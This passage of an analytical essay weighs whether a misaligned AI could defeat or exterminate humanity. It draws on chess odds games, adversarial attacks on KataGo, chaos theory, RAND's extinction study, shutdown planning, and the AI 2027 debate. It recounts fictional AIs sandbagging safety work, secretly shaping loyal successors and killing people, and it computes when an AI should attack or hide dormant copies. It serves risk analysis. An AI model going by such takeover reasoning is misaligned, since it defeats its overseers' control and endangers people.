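Xiong was the only player to come out ahead in the queen-for-knight challenge of March 2026, in which international masters and grandmasters played more than 400 games at that time limit. Even at full queen odds, a person now needs to be close to international master strength to break even with Leela in blitz. titotal, rated more than a thousand points below that level, found queen odds easy against Stockfish. The short time limit may explain some of the gap, but most of it probably comes from Leela's training against imitations of human players.

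People do much better against Leela when they have more time to think. With a rook missing, Leela performed at a rating of 2909 in blitz and 2321 in the long games in Jerusalem, though in Jerusalem it still moved at blitz speed and played up to twelve games at once. Even there, the extra rook was enough to win only for people who made almost no mistakes. Everyone who beat Leela had an accuracy of at least 97%, by Lichess's measure of how closely a player's moves match an engine's choices, and some players lost with 90% or more.

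In Larry Kaufman's experience, quoted by titotal, an extra knight is worth about a thousand rating points to an international master but perhaps fifty to an eight-year-old. Similarly, armies and control of the electricity supply would do little for people who had not noticed the threat or could not agree on a response.

Early in a conflict, humans might have an advantage far larger than a queen. titotal imagines the world's militaries united against an AI that still depends on people for power and computers. But titotal also lists ways the real world favours the cleverer side, including secret information, new technology and betrayal, which is impossible in chess. An AI can also choose when to start the conflict. One reader of the post pointed out that a hostile AI would not reveal itself when it was weakest, so humans would have their full material advantage only if they caught it early.

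Waiting might help the AI even if it gained no resources. Leela improved over two years while giving up the same pieces, in part because its developers made its search better. A safety margin measured against one AI may therefore be too small for its successor.

### A superhuman Go player with a blind spot

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid. They try to surround territory, and they capture groups of enemy stones by enclosing them. KataGo was the strongest publicly available Go program in 2022 and far better than any professional. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained other programs solely to beat KataGo.

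Each attacker played many games against a fixed copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. When it searched ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. The researchers could run that network on any position but could not inspect its internal settings. Their first attacker won 99.9% of its games against a version of KataGo that did not search ahead, by tricking it into ending the game too early. Training this attacker took 0.13% of the computing power used to train KataGo.

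The researchers then blocked that trick and trained a second attacker, which lured KataGo into forming a large ring of stones and leaving it open to capture. This attacker was trained with less than 14% of the compute used to train KataGo, and it won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings. It still won 72% when KataGo examined ten million positions before every move.

The attackers beat KataGo, which beats professionals, but they were bad at Go and ordinary amateurs could beat them. Wang and colleagues also found that human experts could learn the ring trick and use it against several superhuman programs without a computer's help.

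KataGo looks ahead better than any person, but it still lost because it misjudged the positions it was considering. In a takeover plan, this kind of misjudgement would be called a shared cause of failure, since it can spoil every line of play that leads to a ring of stones. It also bears on whether an AI could know that its plan would work. KataGo chooses moves partly by estimating its chance of winning, so if it keeps falling into the same trap, some of those estimates must be badly wrong.

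KataGo's developer responded by adding positions of this kind to its training. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested this defence and two others. The retrained KataGo never lost to the original attacker. But a new attacker, developed from an older one, won 56% of its games against the May 2024 version, even when KataGo examined 65,536 positions per move. Another attacker, which used an unrelated trick to make KataGo give away two stones for no benefit, won 91% of its games against the December 2023 version. In those games KataGo examined 512 positions per move, which is still enough to make it superhuman.

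For the second defence, the researchers put KataGo through nine rounds in which an attacker looked for weaknesses and KataGo trained against it. The final KataGo beat all the attackers from earlier rounds, but a new attacker, trained with less than 5% of the compute used for that KataGo, won 81% of its games when KataGo searched 512 positions per move. For the third, they trained a program with a different type of neural network to professional strength, and ring attacks beat that too. Tseng and colleagues now suspect that the cause is self-play, in which a program trains against itself, because an opponent that plays the same way may never create the positions that expose a mistake. The defences did make attacks take more compute. When the final KataGo searched four times as much, the attacker needed slightly more than four times the training.

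Later research has looked for similar weaknesses in other systems. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) cites the KataGo attack and describes a method, MADRID, that needs no trained attacker to find situations in which a program errs. *When Actions Disappear* (2026) studied an adversary that removes some of the moves available to programs trained by self-play. In one family of small poker games, removing well-chosen moves had 2.2 times the effect of removing random ones in a game with 50 states, and 4.8 times in a game with 5,531. The damaged programs did not recover with further training. These games are tiny compared with Go, and even more so compared with politics. Still, cutting an AI off from a network or a data centre is a crude way of removing its moves, and the result suggests that it could matter a great deal which connections are cut.

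The KataGo attacks depended on playing a great many games against a copy of the program that did not change. A developer has that kind of access to an AI in its own data centre and could use it to look for blind spots before release, but nobody would have such access to an escaped AI that was revising itself. An AI could also use the method against humans, by obtaining a company's monitoring software and practising against a copy of it. So hidden weaknesses, which help no one until they are found, make the outcome of a conflict less certain without clearly favouring humans.

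### Prediction outside the game

A chess engine has complete information about the board and the rules, so it can test millions of continuations before making a move. An AI planning a takeover would have to guess at what it could not see, such as what governments knew or what a rival laboratory had built. Thinking faster would not make a factory finish a test run any sooner. The AI would also lack the practice that the chess engine Leela has had. By December 2025, the versions of Leela that start with pieces missing had played a million games, with no consequences for losing.

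Some things would be hard to predict even with perfect information about the rules. A system is chaotic when small uncertainties grow exponentially. Heninger (2023), writing for the research group AI Impacts, uses pinball as an example. Each time the ball hits one of the round disks on the table, the uncertainty about its position grows about fivefold. After twelve bounces, the uncertainty is about 244 million (5¹²) times larger, so an initial error the size of an atom has become as large as a disk. Measuring the starting position a thousand times more precisely would extend the forecast by only about four bounces.

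Heninger and Johnson (2023) conclude in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* that some things cannot be predicted even with unlimited intelligence. Detailed weather forecasts, for example, become useless after about ten days. Averages often remain predictable, as climate records show, but in some chaotic systems they also change unpredictably.

This is a serious problem for takeover stories in which an AI's small remark sets off a long chain of events ending in its victory. AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) calls such stories ridiculous, because some event in the chain will depend on something nobody can predict. Part of Sable's plan has this weakness, since it needs several people to be careless at the right moments.

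People may be unpredictable too. According to AI Impacts, chaos in networks of neurons can spoil a detailed forecast in less than a second, so an AI could not reliably simulate a person and try out messages until one worked. It would have to rely on rules of thumb about human behavior, as human persuaders do. AI Impacts suggests comparing this conclusion with the most effective brainwashing people have achieved, but has not done so.

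An AI that wrote to a million people asking for help might only need to know roughly how many would agree, not which ones. But such averages are most reliable in ordinary times, and a takeover attempt might change how people behave while the AI is still relying on figures from before the attempt.

*Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence*, a reply to this argument, objects that if chaos made ambitious plans impossible, people couldn't carry them out either, yet they do. Others reply that controlling a system is easier than predicting it. In the comments on *You can't predict a game of pinball*, one reader argues that a player can steer the ball away from the places where small differences matter most. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* likewise describes intelligence as pushing events towards an outcome rather than passively forecasting them.

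The replies are right about plans that an AI can correct as it goes. If errors grow fivefold with each bounce, a player who can nudge the ball after every bounce never has to predict twelve bounces ahead. But steering requires the AI to keep watching and intervening, and each intervention gives people another chance to notice. An AI that has to stay hidden may have to leave events alone for long periods, which is when chaos makes its prediction errors grow the most. Once it no longer needs to hide, it can correct its mistakes much more freely.

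The computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman argue that people with the help of narrow AI tools could compete with a superintelligent AI, because intelligence matters less for long-term goals. They cite Swedish data in which doctors, judges and economists have higher cognitive abilities than mayors, members of parliament and chief executives. AI Impacts considers their conclusion unlikely, and does not claim that chaos would make humans a match for a superintelligence. Extra intelligence may bring smaller gains when the future is chaotic, but it still brings some, and people are bad at many tasks that have nothing to do with chaos.

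### A thousand plans, or too costly to plan

Human chess players tend to choose a line of attack and keep to it, while engines often seem to change aims from one move to the next. In an online discussion of takeover, one participant suggested that an AI would plan as engines do. Human armies need a simple strategy that everyone can coordinate around, while an AI with a far larger working memory could pursue a thousand plans at once. Another imagined a strong AI with a separate plan for every country, and perhaps hundreds more within each.

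The reply was that this assumes planning takes little time and computing power. That is true for Leela, which usually takes one or two seconds per move and can play 22 games at once on a single graphics processor. AI agents based on language models have had more trouble planning, even over the medium term, and recovering when a plan goes wrong. Planning might be a particular weakness of the first AIs able to threaten humanity, in which case they would plan less than people do. Nintil also points out that an AI that needs a year to decide what to do next is not much of a threat.

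Carrying out a thousand plans would be risky, even if planning were easy. A blunder in one of Leela's 22 games does not affect the other 21. Plans for different countries could use separate resources, but they would all depend on the same secret, and news of an attempt in one country would soon reach the others. If each of a thousand plans had an independent one in a thousand chance of exposing the AI, the chance that none of them did so would be only 37%. An AI might therefore do better to prepare a thousand plans and act on only a few.

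The amount of computation that planning takes may also determine how much warning people get. If early AIs need a lot of it, the first to attempt a takeover may have few fallbacks and a poor idea of its chances, and its failure could alert everyone else. People may never get that warning if planning comes to need little computation before any AI makes an attempt.

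## RAND's study of three routes to human extinction

An AI that attempts a takeover relies on the world it is attacking for electricity and chips, so it could do terrible harm to people and still leave itself worse off. Vermeer, Lathrop and Moon of the RAND Corporation, an American institute known for its work on nuclear strategy, encountered this problem when they studied whether an AI could kill everyone. They published the results in May 2025 as *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*.

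In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, lead author Michael Vermeer describes the project. His team began with the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, because humans are too adaptable, numerous and widely spread. The team asked only whether an AI could kill everyone, not whether it would try, and did not count the collapse of society as extinction. Forecasters often put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at between 0 and 10%, but the team doubted that such figures were much use to policymakers.

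### The finding on each route

The team looked at nuclear war, engineered disease and deliberate climate change, and asked how an AI might exploit each.

RAND's researchers found no plausible way for an AI to cause extinction through nuclear war. They considered an AI that a government had given a role in nuclear decisions, an AI that deceived the people in charge, and an AI that took control without permission. Even if an AI launched all of the world's roughly 12,000 warheads, the explosions, fallout and nuclear winter would most likely leave survivors who could rebuild.

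The RAND researchers were less sure about engineered disease. According to The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025), they could not determine whether it was a likely extinction risk, but they could not rule it out. The main obstacle they saw to extinction was that some communities would isolate themselves.

Ordinary climate change would leave people somewhere to live, perhaps near the poles, even if an AI sped it up. Deliberate warming with far stronger greenhouse gases might leave nowhere habitable. The researchers called this "a true extinction threat and a potential falsification of our hypothesis", but added that it was unclear what an AI would contribute.

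Vermeer concludes that it would be very hard, though not impossible, for an AI to cause human extinction. The team mostly judged the routes one at a time, but noted that a capable attacker might combine them and that the survivors of one catastrophe would be more vulnerable to the next. In *Extinction of the human species*, a review of the academic literature, ÓhÉigeartaigh (2025) likewise considers nuclear war unlikely to cause extinction directly and thinks disease is most plausible as one factor among several. Two researchers cited in the review call extinction from engineered disease extremely unlikely, while the philosopher Toby Ord puts the chance at 1 in 30 over the coming century.

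The RAND team concluded that an AI would fail to cause extinction unless it had all four of these:

- the objective of causing human extinction;
- control over the physical systems that create the threat;
- the ability to persuade or deceive people, and to hide its actions for long enough;
- the ability to keep running without people to maintain it.

Vermeer thinks somebody could plausibly build an AI with all four, perhaps without meaning to.

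The first item on the list is open to question. ÓhÉigeartaigh describes a scenario in which an AI has no wish to kill people but is indifferent to them, and they die when it alters the environment on a huge scale for its own purposes. That would take great industrial power, so RAND's condition is more convincing for an AI that attacks early than for one that already controls the world's factories.

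### Killing most people and killing everyone

A disease that killed 99.99% of the world's roughly eight billion people would leave about 800,000. Vermeer says a few thousand people could eventually revive the species. To reduce the survivors to 4,000, an attacker would have to kill 199 out of every 200 of them, and they would be the people who were hardest to reach the first time.

A catastrophe could kill billions of people without causing extinction. ÓhÉigeartaigh's review cites an estimate that a nuclear war between Russia and the United States could kill more than five billion people, mostly through famine, though other modellers expect milder effects. Even under the higher estimate, about three billion people would still be alive. To cause extinction, a catastrophe would have to kill almost everyone, in every environment people inhabit, and leave any survivors unable to feed themselves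 or have children. People would also have to fail to learn about the threat and adapt to it.

An AI that needs money in the earlier stages of an extinction plan can get it through any one of several routes, but in the last stage it has to eliminate every surviving group. Suppose a thousand isolated groups could each carry on alone, and the AI has an independent 99% chance of eliminating each one. Its chance of eliminating them all is 0.99^1000, or about 1 in 23,000. At 99.9% per group, the chance is 37%. For a 99% chance of eliminating them all, the AI's chance of failure could be no more than about 1 in 100,000 per group.

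This time, the independence assumption understates the AI's chances. If the AI had overwhelming power everywhere, that advantage would help it against all the groups at once. It could also go back for any group it missed, but only if it still worked after society had collapsed, which is why RAND's fourth capability matters so much.

A takeover does not need this last stage. *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*, a reply from the Existential Risk Observatory, which campaigns on such risks, points out that people who seize power seldom kill all their new subjects. In 1940, the Netherlands surrendered after the German bombing of Rotterdam killed 1,150 people, roughly 0.01% of the country's nine million inhabitants. Once an AI had lasting control, it could cause extinction whenever and however it chose.

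The comparison slightly overstates the AI's position, because the Dutch surrendered to an enemy whose army was already in the country, and an AI without an army would have to make its threats credible in some other way. But the Observatory is right that the number of deaths needed for control can be tiny. Even the worst cases fall short of extinction. By one estimate in ÓhÉigeartaigh's review, epidemics killed 90% of the indigenous population of the Americas after Europeans arrived. The survivors were numerous enough to continue as peoples, but they lost control of most of two continents. RAND's finding that humans are hard to wipe out is therefore little evidence that they are hard to defeat.

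The Observatory also asks why a far more intelligent attacker would restrict itself to three routes chosen by RAND. That is a fair objection to the RAND team's original hypothesis, which covered any tool an AI might have. As one reader complained, the Observatory's reply does not describe a fourth route. The number and spread of human settlements would hinder most other routes too, so RAND's doubts about a quick extinction probably extend beyond the cases it studied.

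### What an early strike would destroy

Yudkowsky has written that losing to a powerful AI could look like everybody on Earth falling over dead in the same second. AI Impacts replies in *A TAI which kills all humans might also doom itself* (TAI stands for transformative AI) that both sides can lose a war. If everyone died tomorrow, the AI would have beaten its opponents but also killed the people who maintain it.

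Data centres need electricity from a grid that people run. Power stations have many parts that break, and people make and fit the replacements. AI Impacts estimates that GPUs last about five to seven years, and making new ones takes one of the most complicated supply chains in existence. Much of the necessary knowledge is in the heads of engineers who learned it through apprenticeship, and other companies have struggled to copy it. RAND's researchers concluded that once an engineered disease had killed enough people, "the infrastructure that AI currently depends on for functionality would almost certainly shut down."

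The chip industry also has few fallbacks. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026) explains that a handful of firms dominate several stages of production and cannot replace one another. The Dutch firm ASML has a unique position in the most advanced machines for printing circuits, Taiwan's TSMC is central to making the chips, and a few Korean and American firms supply the memory. An AI that had to reproduce ten such stages by itself, with a 95% chance of success at each, would succeed at all ten about 60% of the time.

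Some people who expect an AI to win reply that it could start again from very little, perhaps one solar-powered chip and a robot able to build other robots. Sceptics answer that today's robots and solar panels are made by the same supply chains and would start to fail within weeks or months. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) notes that AI would depend less on scarce chips and large data centres if capable systems came to need fewer resources. An AI that needed only 2,000 GPUs, like Sable's escaped copy, might run on salvaged chips for years, though it would still need electricity.

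An AI that did not care about its own survival might attack even while it depended on human industry. AI Impacts replies that the usual argument for why an AI would kill everyone assumes it has long-term goals, and such an AI needs to survive to pursue them. But AI Impacts concedes that humans sometimes commit murder-suicide and that an AI might too. Dependence on human industry therefore gives a patient, calculating AI a reason to hold back, but offers much less protection against a reckless or confused one.

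### Securing robots or sparing the workers

A patient AI has two obvious ways around the problem. It can learn to do the work itself with robots, or it can keep the necessary people alive and make them work for it. Sable keeps human industry running for this reason.

Robots with hands as good as ours would remove only part of the difficulty. AI Impacts points out that most people have good hands and still cannot make a computer chip. The AI would have to practise each skill and check that it could run the whole supply chain, or risk its future on untested abilities. People would also notice an AI manufacturing semiconductors or running its own power grid much more easily than they would notice it lying about its goals.

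This last point is weaker if people ask the AI to practise. Companies already want machines that can run factories, and the forecast *AI 2027* describes a robot economy that humans help to build. If a chip-maker was paying to train an AI in chip-making, the AI would only have to conceal what it meant to do afterwards, not the training itself.

An AI that coerced or persuaded people to work for it would not have to wait for robots, but it would need many workers in many companies and countries. AI Impacts argues that controlling them all would be much harder than winning over a small group chosen for the purpose. The workers would also have chances to sabotage the equipment for as long as the AI needed them. Dependence on human labour is therefore a reason to doubt early extermination, but only a partial reason to doubt early conquest, because an AI that forced engineers to keep its data centres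 running would already have taken over if it could hold on to power.

Either course makes the plan longer. Suppose an AI that strikes at once has an 80% chance of eliminating its opponents but only a 30% chance of keeping itself running afterwards, which gives it an overall chance of 24%. If five years spent building robots and practising would raise the second figure to 90%, the overall chance would be 72%, provided the AI got through those years. If the risk of waiting is 10% a year, it gets through 59% of the time, and its overall chance is about 43%. At 20% a year, the overall chance is just under 24%, so the AI gains nothing by preparing. At 30%, it is 12%.

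Complete independence might take far longer than five years. *Reframing AGI Confrontation with Off Earth Autonomy* (2026) considers an AI that escapes human interference by building an industry in space, which might take several decades to a century. For most of that time the AI would still benefit from Earth's factories and energy, and might strongly depend on them. If waiting carried a 10% risk each year, the AI would have about a 4% chance of lasting thirty years. But the paper also describes dependence as "neither binary nor permanent", since an AI needs people a little less with each new machine it can build for itself. The yearly risk might also fall if people came to trust the AI or rely on it.

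A reader of AI Impacts' post complained that it contains no attempt to solve these problems from the AI's point of view, and so omits obvious partial solutions. The reader still agreed that an AI would need people for more than zero days, and thought the interesting question was how many, which neither the post nor RAND's study answers.

### Making a shutdown bearable

Humans can also switch off the infrastructure an AI needs. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, lists five things an out-of-control AI would depend on: data centres, networks, robots, factories and power. The paper groups responses into three classes. The mildest affects no more than a single data centre. The next includes closing groups of data centres and cutting networks. In the most extreme, governments shut down power and production over wide areas and accept catastrophic harm to prevent something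 worse.

People may be unwilling to order such a shutdown because it could disrupt food, water and medical care for billions. The disruption would also be worse the more work people had handed to AI. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) observes that an organisation may keep the legal authority and physical access to switch a system off, yet find this increasingly hard to do because it has nothing to use instead. Independent backup systems, staff who still know how to do the work and well-tested procedures for changing over would all reduce the disruption.

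Gruetzemacher argues that governments should make supplies of food, medicine and power more resilient so that society can survive its own emergency measures. Leaders who expect a shutdown to do manageable harm are more likely to authorise one. As an invented example, suppose they rate the loss of human control as a harm of 100 and a long power cut as a harm of 40, and the power cut would certainly stop the AI. They should order it if they are more than 40% sure the threat is real. If preparation reduces the harm of the power cut to 10, they need to be only 10% sure. But nine out of ten alarms at that level would be false, and acting on each one would still do some harm. Gruetzemacher wants extremely high confidence before anyone orders the most extreme measures, but admits that it may be impossible to get in time.

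Better preparation should also make a takeover harder to plan, because an AI could no longer count on its opponents being afraid to act. Suppose its plan has a 70% chance of success if nobody shuts anything down, and a shutdown would defeat it in 80% of the cases where it would otherwise succeed. The plan's overall chance of success is 64% if the AI thinks there is a 10% chance that leaders will order a shutdown, and 36% if it thinks there is a 60% chance. By the expected-value rule set out earlier, an AI that needed a 60% chance of success would go ahead in the first case but leave humans alone in the second. An AI that expected almost nothing from its peaceful alternative, and so needed only a 6% chance, would go ahead in both.

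An AI might also survive a shutdown. Gruetzemacher warns that it might leave dormant copies of itself, which would start again when people relaxed their controls. Such copies would make an attempt more attractive to the AI, because it would lose less by failing. People would also have to live without power or networks for longer, which makes stores of food and medicine even more important.

### The evidence for deterrence

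Gruetzemacher presents deterrence as a consequence of his framework and reports no experiment that tests it. The best support for it is the calculation above, which implies that an AI that weighs its chances should be less willing to act when they fall. Deterrence therefore requires an AI that knows about the preparations, believes that leaders would use them and estimates its chances reasonably well. An overconfident AI might not be deterred.

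Some evidence supports the more modest claim that resilience would help people respond. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on RAND exercises in which participants faced a "robot insurgency". They prioritized rapid analysis of AI and cyber threats, tougher critical infrastructure, and a detailed plan made before the crisis. These choices show what people in an imagined emergency wished they had prepared, but not how an AI would have reacted to the preparations.

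Real cases are unlikely to settle the question soon. According to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), the 2026 International AI Safety Report judged that existing systems could not cause humanity to lose control, so none had a workable takeover plan to abandon. Deterrence would be hard to observe even in a more capable AI, because an AI that had dropped its plan would behave much like one that had never had a plan.

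No one has yet built much of the proposed deterrent. Researchers have studied how to feed people after a global catastrophe, but Gruetzemacher says that no state has acted on their findings. Building the deterrent slowly could also be dangerous. He notes that an AI that expects its developers to replace it soon may take large risks, and an AI that watched governments stock food and practise shutdowns would have a similar reason to act before they finished.

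## AI 2027 and Vitalik Buterin's objections

An AI that depends on human industry can delay a takeover until it no longer does. In April 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and three colleagues published *AI 2027*, a forecast written as a story, in which the AIs do this. In the "race" ending, which the authors thought the more likely of two, almost everyone is dead by the end of 2030.

### How the race ending goes

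AI 2027 follows OpenBrain, a fictional American company slightly ahead of its Chinese rival, DeepCent. In September 2027 OpenBrain has an AI called Agent-4, which is better at AI research than any human and has goals of its own. OpenBrain will let Agent-4 design the next model as long as it seems trustworthy, so Agent-4 doesn't try to escape. Instead, it holds back research that would lead to its replacement and secretly works out how to make the next model loyal to it.

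OpenBrain nearly catches Agent-4. An older model, Agent-3, finds that Agent-4 does better at some safety research when random noise disturbs its workings, which suggests that it had been doing the work badly on purpose. Probes of Agent-4's internal activity suggest that it often thinks about deception and takeover. After someone leaks a memo about this to the press, a committee of company and government representatives debates whether to stop using Agent-4. DeepCent is only two months behind, and the committee votes six to four to keep using it. In the other ending, the committee votes to stop, and OpenBrain slows down, rebuilds its AI so that people can follow its reasoning, and keeps control.

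After the vote, Agent-4 builds Agent-5 to gather power and remove threats on its behalf. By December 2027 Agent-5 could plausibly attempt a coup, but humans could probably still switch it off. It turns to office politics and lobbying instead, and senior officials soon can't imagine working without it. It breaks rules only when it is extremely sure nobody will notice.

In the AI 2027 scenario, the United States and China each let their AIs run factories and weapons programmes during 2028, because each fears the other will do so first. By the end of the year the new factories are making a million robots a month. In 2029 the two governments agree to replace their AIs with a single successor, Consensus-1, which is supposed to serve both countries. It actually serves the two AIs that designed it, which have made a bargain with each other. Consensus-1 waits until mid-2030, when people are getting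 in the way of its expansion, and then kills nearly all of them with engineered diseases.

In the podcast interview *50 - Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (AXRP, 2026), Lifland, who co-wrote the scenario, says that its AIs are "not in a rush" and want to be almost certain that they can survive without people. He regards human defeat as overdetermined by then, and the diseases as just one way it could happen.

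These AIs have little to lose by waiting. Agent-5's goals involve expanding into space, so starting a few years late would lose it only a tiny fraction of what it could eventually reach, while a failed coup might lose it everything. Waiting also gets safer over time, because people trust the AIs more with each week that passes without any sign of treachery, and after the 2029 deal no rival is left to overtake them.

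An AI that fears replacement has more reason to act early. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a coup would have a 50% chance of success now and a 99% chance in two and a half years. If the risk of waiting is 2% a year, an AI that waits has a 94% chance of success. If the risk is instead 40% a year, because its developers may replace it with a model that has other goals, waiting gives it only a 28% chance, and it does better to act at once. Agent-4 avoids this choice by making sure that its replacement will work for it.

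But the AIs are patient only late in the story. Agent-4's takeover attempt begins in 2027, when it sets out to build a loyal successor. Its overseers already suspect it by then, and they would have stopped it if two committee members had voted differently. Lifland's "extremely high probability" refers to the AIs' ability to survive alone in 2030. The plan as a whole was much less certain to work, and it fails in one of the story's two endings.

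### Buterin's case for the defence

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, accepts most of the AI 2027 scenario for the sake of argument but disputes its last step. In *My response to AI 2027* (2025), he objects that the leading AI gains almost godlike powers while everyone else's ability to defend themselves stays roughly as it is today. Yet in the same scenario, medicine cures cancer and even ageing by 2029. He argues that if the strongest AI can cover fields and forests with factories by 2030, the second-strongest can fit our buildings with sensors, lamps and filters.

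Buterin's main example is disease. Better air filtering and ultraviolet lamps might cut the spread of an airborne infection fourfold. Tests that tell people within hours that they are infected might cut it threefold, and a simple boost to the immune system 1.5-fold. Together these would cut it 18-fold, which he thinks is enough to stop any existing airborne disease from spreading, even measles. Constant monitoring of the environment for unknown viruses would make a secret outbreak much harder. He admits that these defenses don't cover every weapon in the story, such as tiny drones, but doubts that the others could produce such a sudden and complete victory.

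Such defences would work only if Consensus-1 does not control all the world's police and other physical security, cannot hack everyone's defences at once, and does not control information so thoroughly that nobody wants to defend themselves. Buterin thinks the first condition may or may not hold, depending on whether governments buy everything from one supplier or build up local alternatives.

Buterin is unusually optimistic about defending against hacking. An attacker with the only superintelligent bug-finder would find plenty of bugs, but if everyone had such tools, programmers could find and fix the bugs before releasing their software. He adds that *AI 2027* imagines a hundred million superintelligent copies thinking 2,400 times faster than people. If even they couldn't write secure code for the systems that keep us alive, he says, superintelligence must be less powerful than the story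 assumes. This is a good argument that secure code is possible, but it doesn't show that humans would get it, because the copies in the story work against them.

Buterin wants people to protect themselves from manipulation with personal AIs that run on their own devices and are loyal to them. A person facing a superhuman persuader would then have help from an analyst only slightly less capable. Giving everybody one within a few years would be very hard, but he thinks it might be enough to give them to politicians, civil servants and a few programmers.

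Buterin argues that an AI that already held a powerful position might not risk an attack that was likely to fail even partly. He does not claim that humans would win a war against Consensus-1. The expected-value rule supports him. Suppose Consensus-1 values a world without people at 100, its position in early 2030 at 95, and the aftermath of a failed attack at 20. It should attack only if its chance of success is more than about 94%. An AI facing replacement, with a peaceful alternative worth only 25, should attack if its chance is better than about 6%. Partial defences therefore do most to deter an AI that is already satisfied with its position.

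Consensus-1 is in a comfortable position because it already runs the world. Deterring it at that stage would save billions of lives but would not return control to humans. One reply to Buterin similarly argues that even if the French electricity grid could resist superintelligent hackers, France would still have to defeat a robot army built by the world's two largest economies.

### Who builds the defences?

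Kokotajlo (2025), in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, agrees that careful preparation by a friendly superintelligence and a technology company could foil any particular attack. But the race ending has no friendly superintelligence, and nobody in it has learned how to make an AI loyal to anyone, so the personal analysts Buterin wants don't exist. The only AIs able to design the new medical devices are the ones planning to kill the patients, and they would sabotage any defence that mattered.

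Buterin gets the 18-fold reduction by multiplying the effects of three separate defences (filters, tests and immune treatments). If one hostile AI designed all three, they would share a cause of failure, which would undermine that calculation.

The researcher Tom Davidson pointed out in the same discussion that sabotage carries its own risks for the AI. OpenBrain's staff, who don't want to die, could ask their AI for the fifty most promising defensive projects and ask human experts for another fifty. If the experts had a good idea that the AI should have thought of, the staff would have evidence that it was holding back, and could train it to stop. Kokotajlo answered that an AI could fund plenty of impressive projects and neglect only those that would get in its way. People already disagree about what AI companies ought to be doing, so a gap in the list wouldn't prove that the AI was holding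 back. He conceded that it would be different if everyone at OpenBrain wanted the defences and distrusted the AI.

They also disagreed about how far behind a friendly AI could be and still help. Kokotajlo fears that a six-month lag would be fatal, since the stronger AI could think of an attack the defenders had missed or undermine their preparations. He would be more hopeful if several American companies stayed within three months of one another, but he expects that making an AI trustworthy would set a company back by more than three months. Davidson replied that six months doesn't seem long when factories and robots take years to build.

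Kokotajlo's argument is stronger than Buterin's for the race ending as written, because Buterin's defenders need at least one capable AI they can trust, and there isn't one in the story. Kokotajlo's argument is weaker for defences that people can build and check themselves. Air filters and ultraviolet lamps already exist, and an engineer can measure whether they work without relying on a superintelligence. If people installed them before 2027, Agent-5 would have difficulty sabotaging them unnoticed.

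People might not install these defenses in time, since protective technology often arrives after the harm or not at all. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who hadn't yet read Buterin's essay, asked why, before chatbots began causing delusions, nobody had built an AI to talk people out of them. He also noted that even after Covid-19, governments hadn't shut down laboratory research that makes viruses more dangerous.

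Kokotajlo conceded some of the criticism of the ending. He suspects that a real takeover would be "a lot less... clean" than the story, perhaps a messy war, and says the authors were under pressure to keep the story short and simple. He still expects humans to lose such a war, because the AI would be more skilled and in a stronger position.

### A route nobody has thought of

The researcher Abram Demski made another reply in the discussion, which applies no matter who builds the defences. He argued that a misaligned superintelligence would probably choose a better way to kill people than any plan we could come up with. If so, we learn little from showing that one plan would fail. *AI 2027* similarly compares its guesses about Agent-4's strategy to predicting the moves of a far better chess player.

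Part of Demski's claim follows from simple logic. If the AI knows every plan that people know, and judges them well, its best plan is at least as good as the best of ours. This only sets a minimum. If the best plan anyone can name has a 40% chance of success, the AI's plan has at least a 40% chance, but the argument doesn't show that it has a 99% chance. Defences against the known plans also lower the minimum. If they cut the best known plan's chance to 10%, the AI needs a much better plan of its own to get back to 40%.

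Like Yudkowsky and Soares's appeal to unanticipated channels, the rest of the claim can be made against any defence, which makes it just as hard to test. Critics' failure to refute it therefore shouldn't count for much in its favour.

Researchers could test this on a smaller scale by securing a computer network as well as they know how, letting a stronger AI attack it in a closed environment, and recording how often it got in by a route they hadn't listed. They could then repeat the test with larger gaps in ability and better defences. Demski's reply would look stronger if the AI kept finding new routes with little extra effort, whereas a sharp drop in its success with each improvement in the defences would support Buterin. The experiments on the Go program KataGo fell in between, since new attacks kept beating the repaired program but took more computing power to find. Even a long series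 of such tests would leave some doubt about a takeover, because the AI would face whole societies and have far more routes to choose from.

Kokotajlo challenged Buterin to write his own version of *AI 2027*, in a few pages, showing who builds the defences, when they do it, and why the misaligned AIs fail to stop them. He predicts that anyone who tries will run into trouble, because the defenders won't have the skill to build the tools until 2028, when Agent-5 may already be working against them. Writing a story can expose a gap in an argument, though it can't show how likely the events are. Lifland recalled in an AXRP interview that he and his colleagues also struggled when writing *AI 2027*. They tried to write a good ending that didn't rely on solving alignment in two or three months, and couldn't find one that seemed realistic.

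### The revised timeline

Buterin says his case gets stronger the longer advanced AI takes to arrive, and Kokotajlo agrees that more time would leave more room for defences. The dates in AI 2027 therefore matter to their dispute, and Kokotajlo and his co-authors have moved their forecasts both earlier and later. When they began writing, Kokotajlo's median estimate for AI that could automate essentially all human work was 2027, but it had moved later by the time they published.

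Recent forecasts from the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, focus on an earlier milestone, the "automated coder". This is the point at which an AI company would rather lose all its human programmers than stop using AI to write code. The *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for this milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August 2026 the group shortened its forecasts slightly again. It judged that real progress had been about 70–90% as fast as in the *AI 2027* story. At 75% of the story's pace, the automated coder would arrive in mid-2027, and at 60%, in early 2028. The story reaches the "superhuman coder", a similar but somewhat more demanding milestone, in March 2027.

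These forecasts assume that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible, with no government slowing it down. They are about what AIs will be able to do, so they are not evidence that the AIs will have hostile goals or that a patient plan would work. The AI Futures Project found that one of its larger errors was about politics. In AI 2027, China merges its AI companies into a national project by mid-2026, but the group has seen no sign of this.

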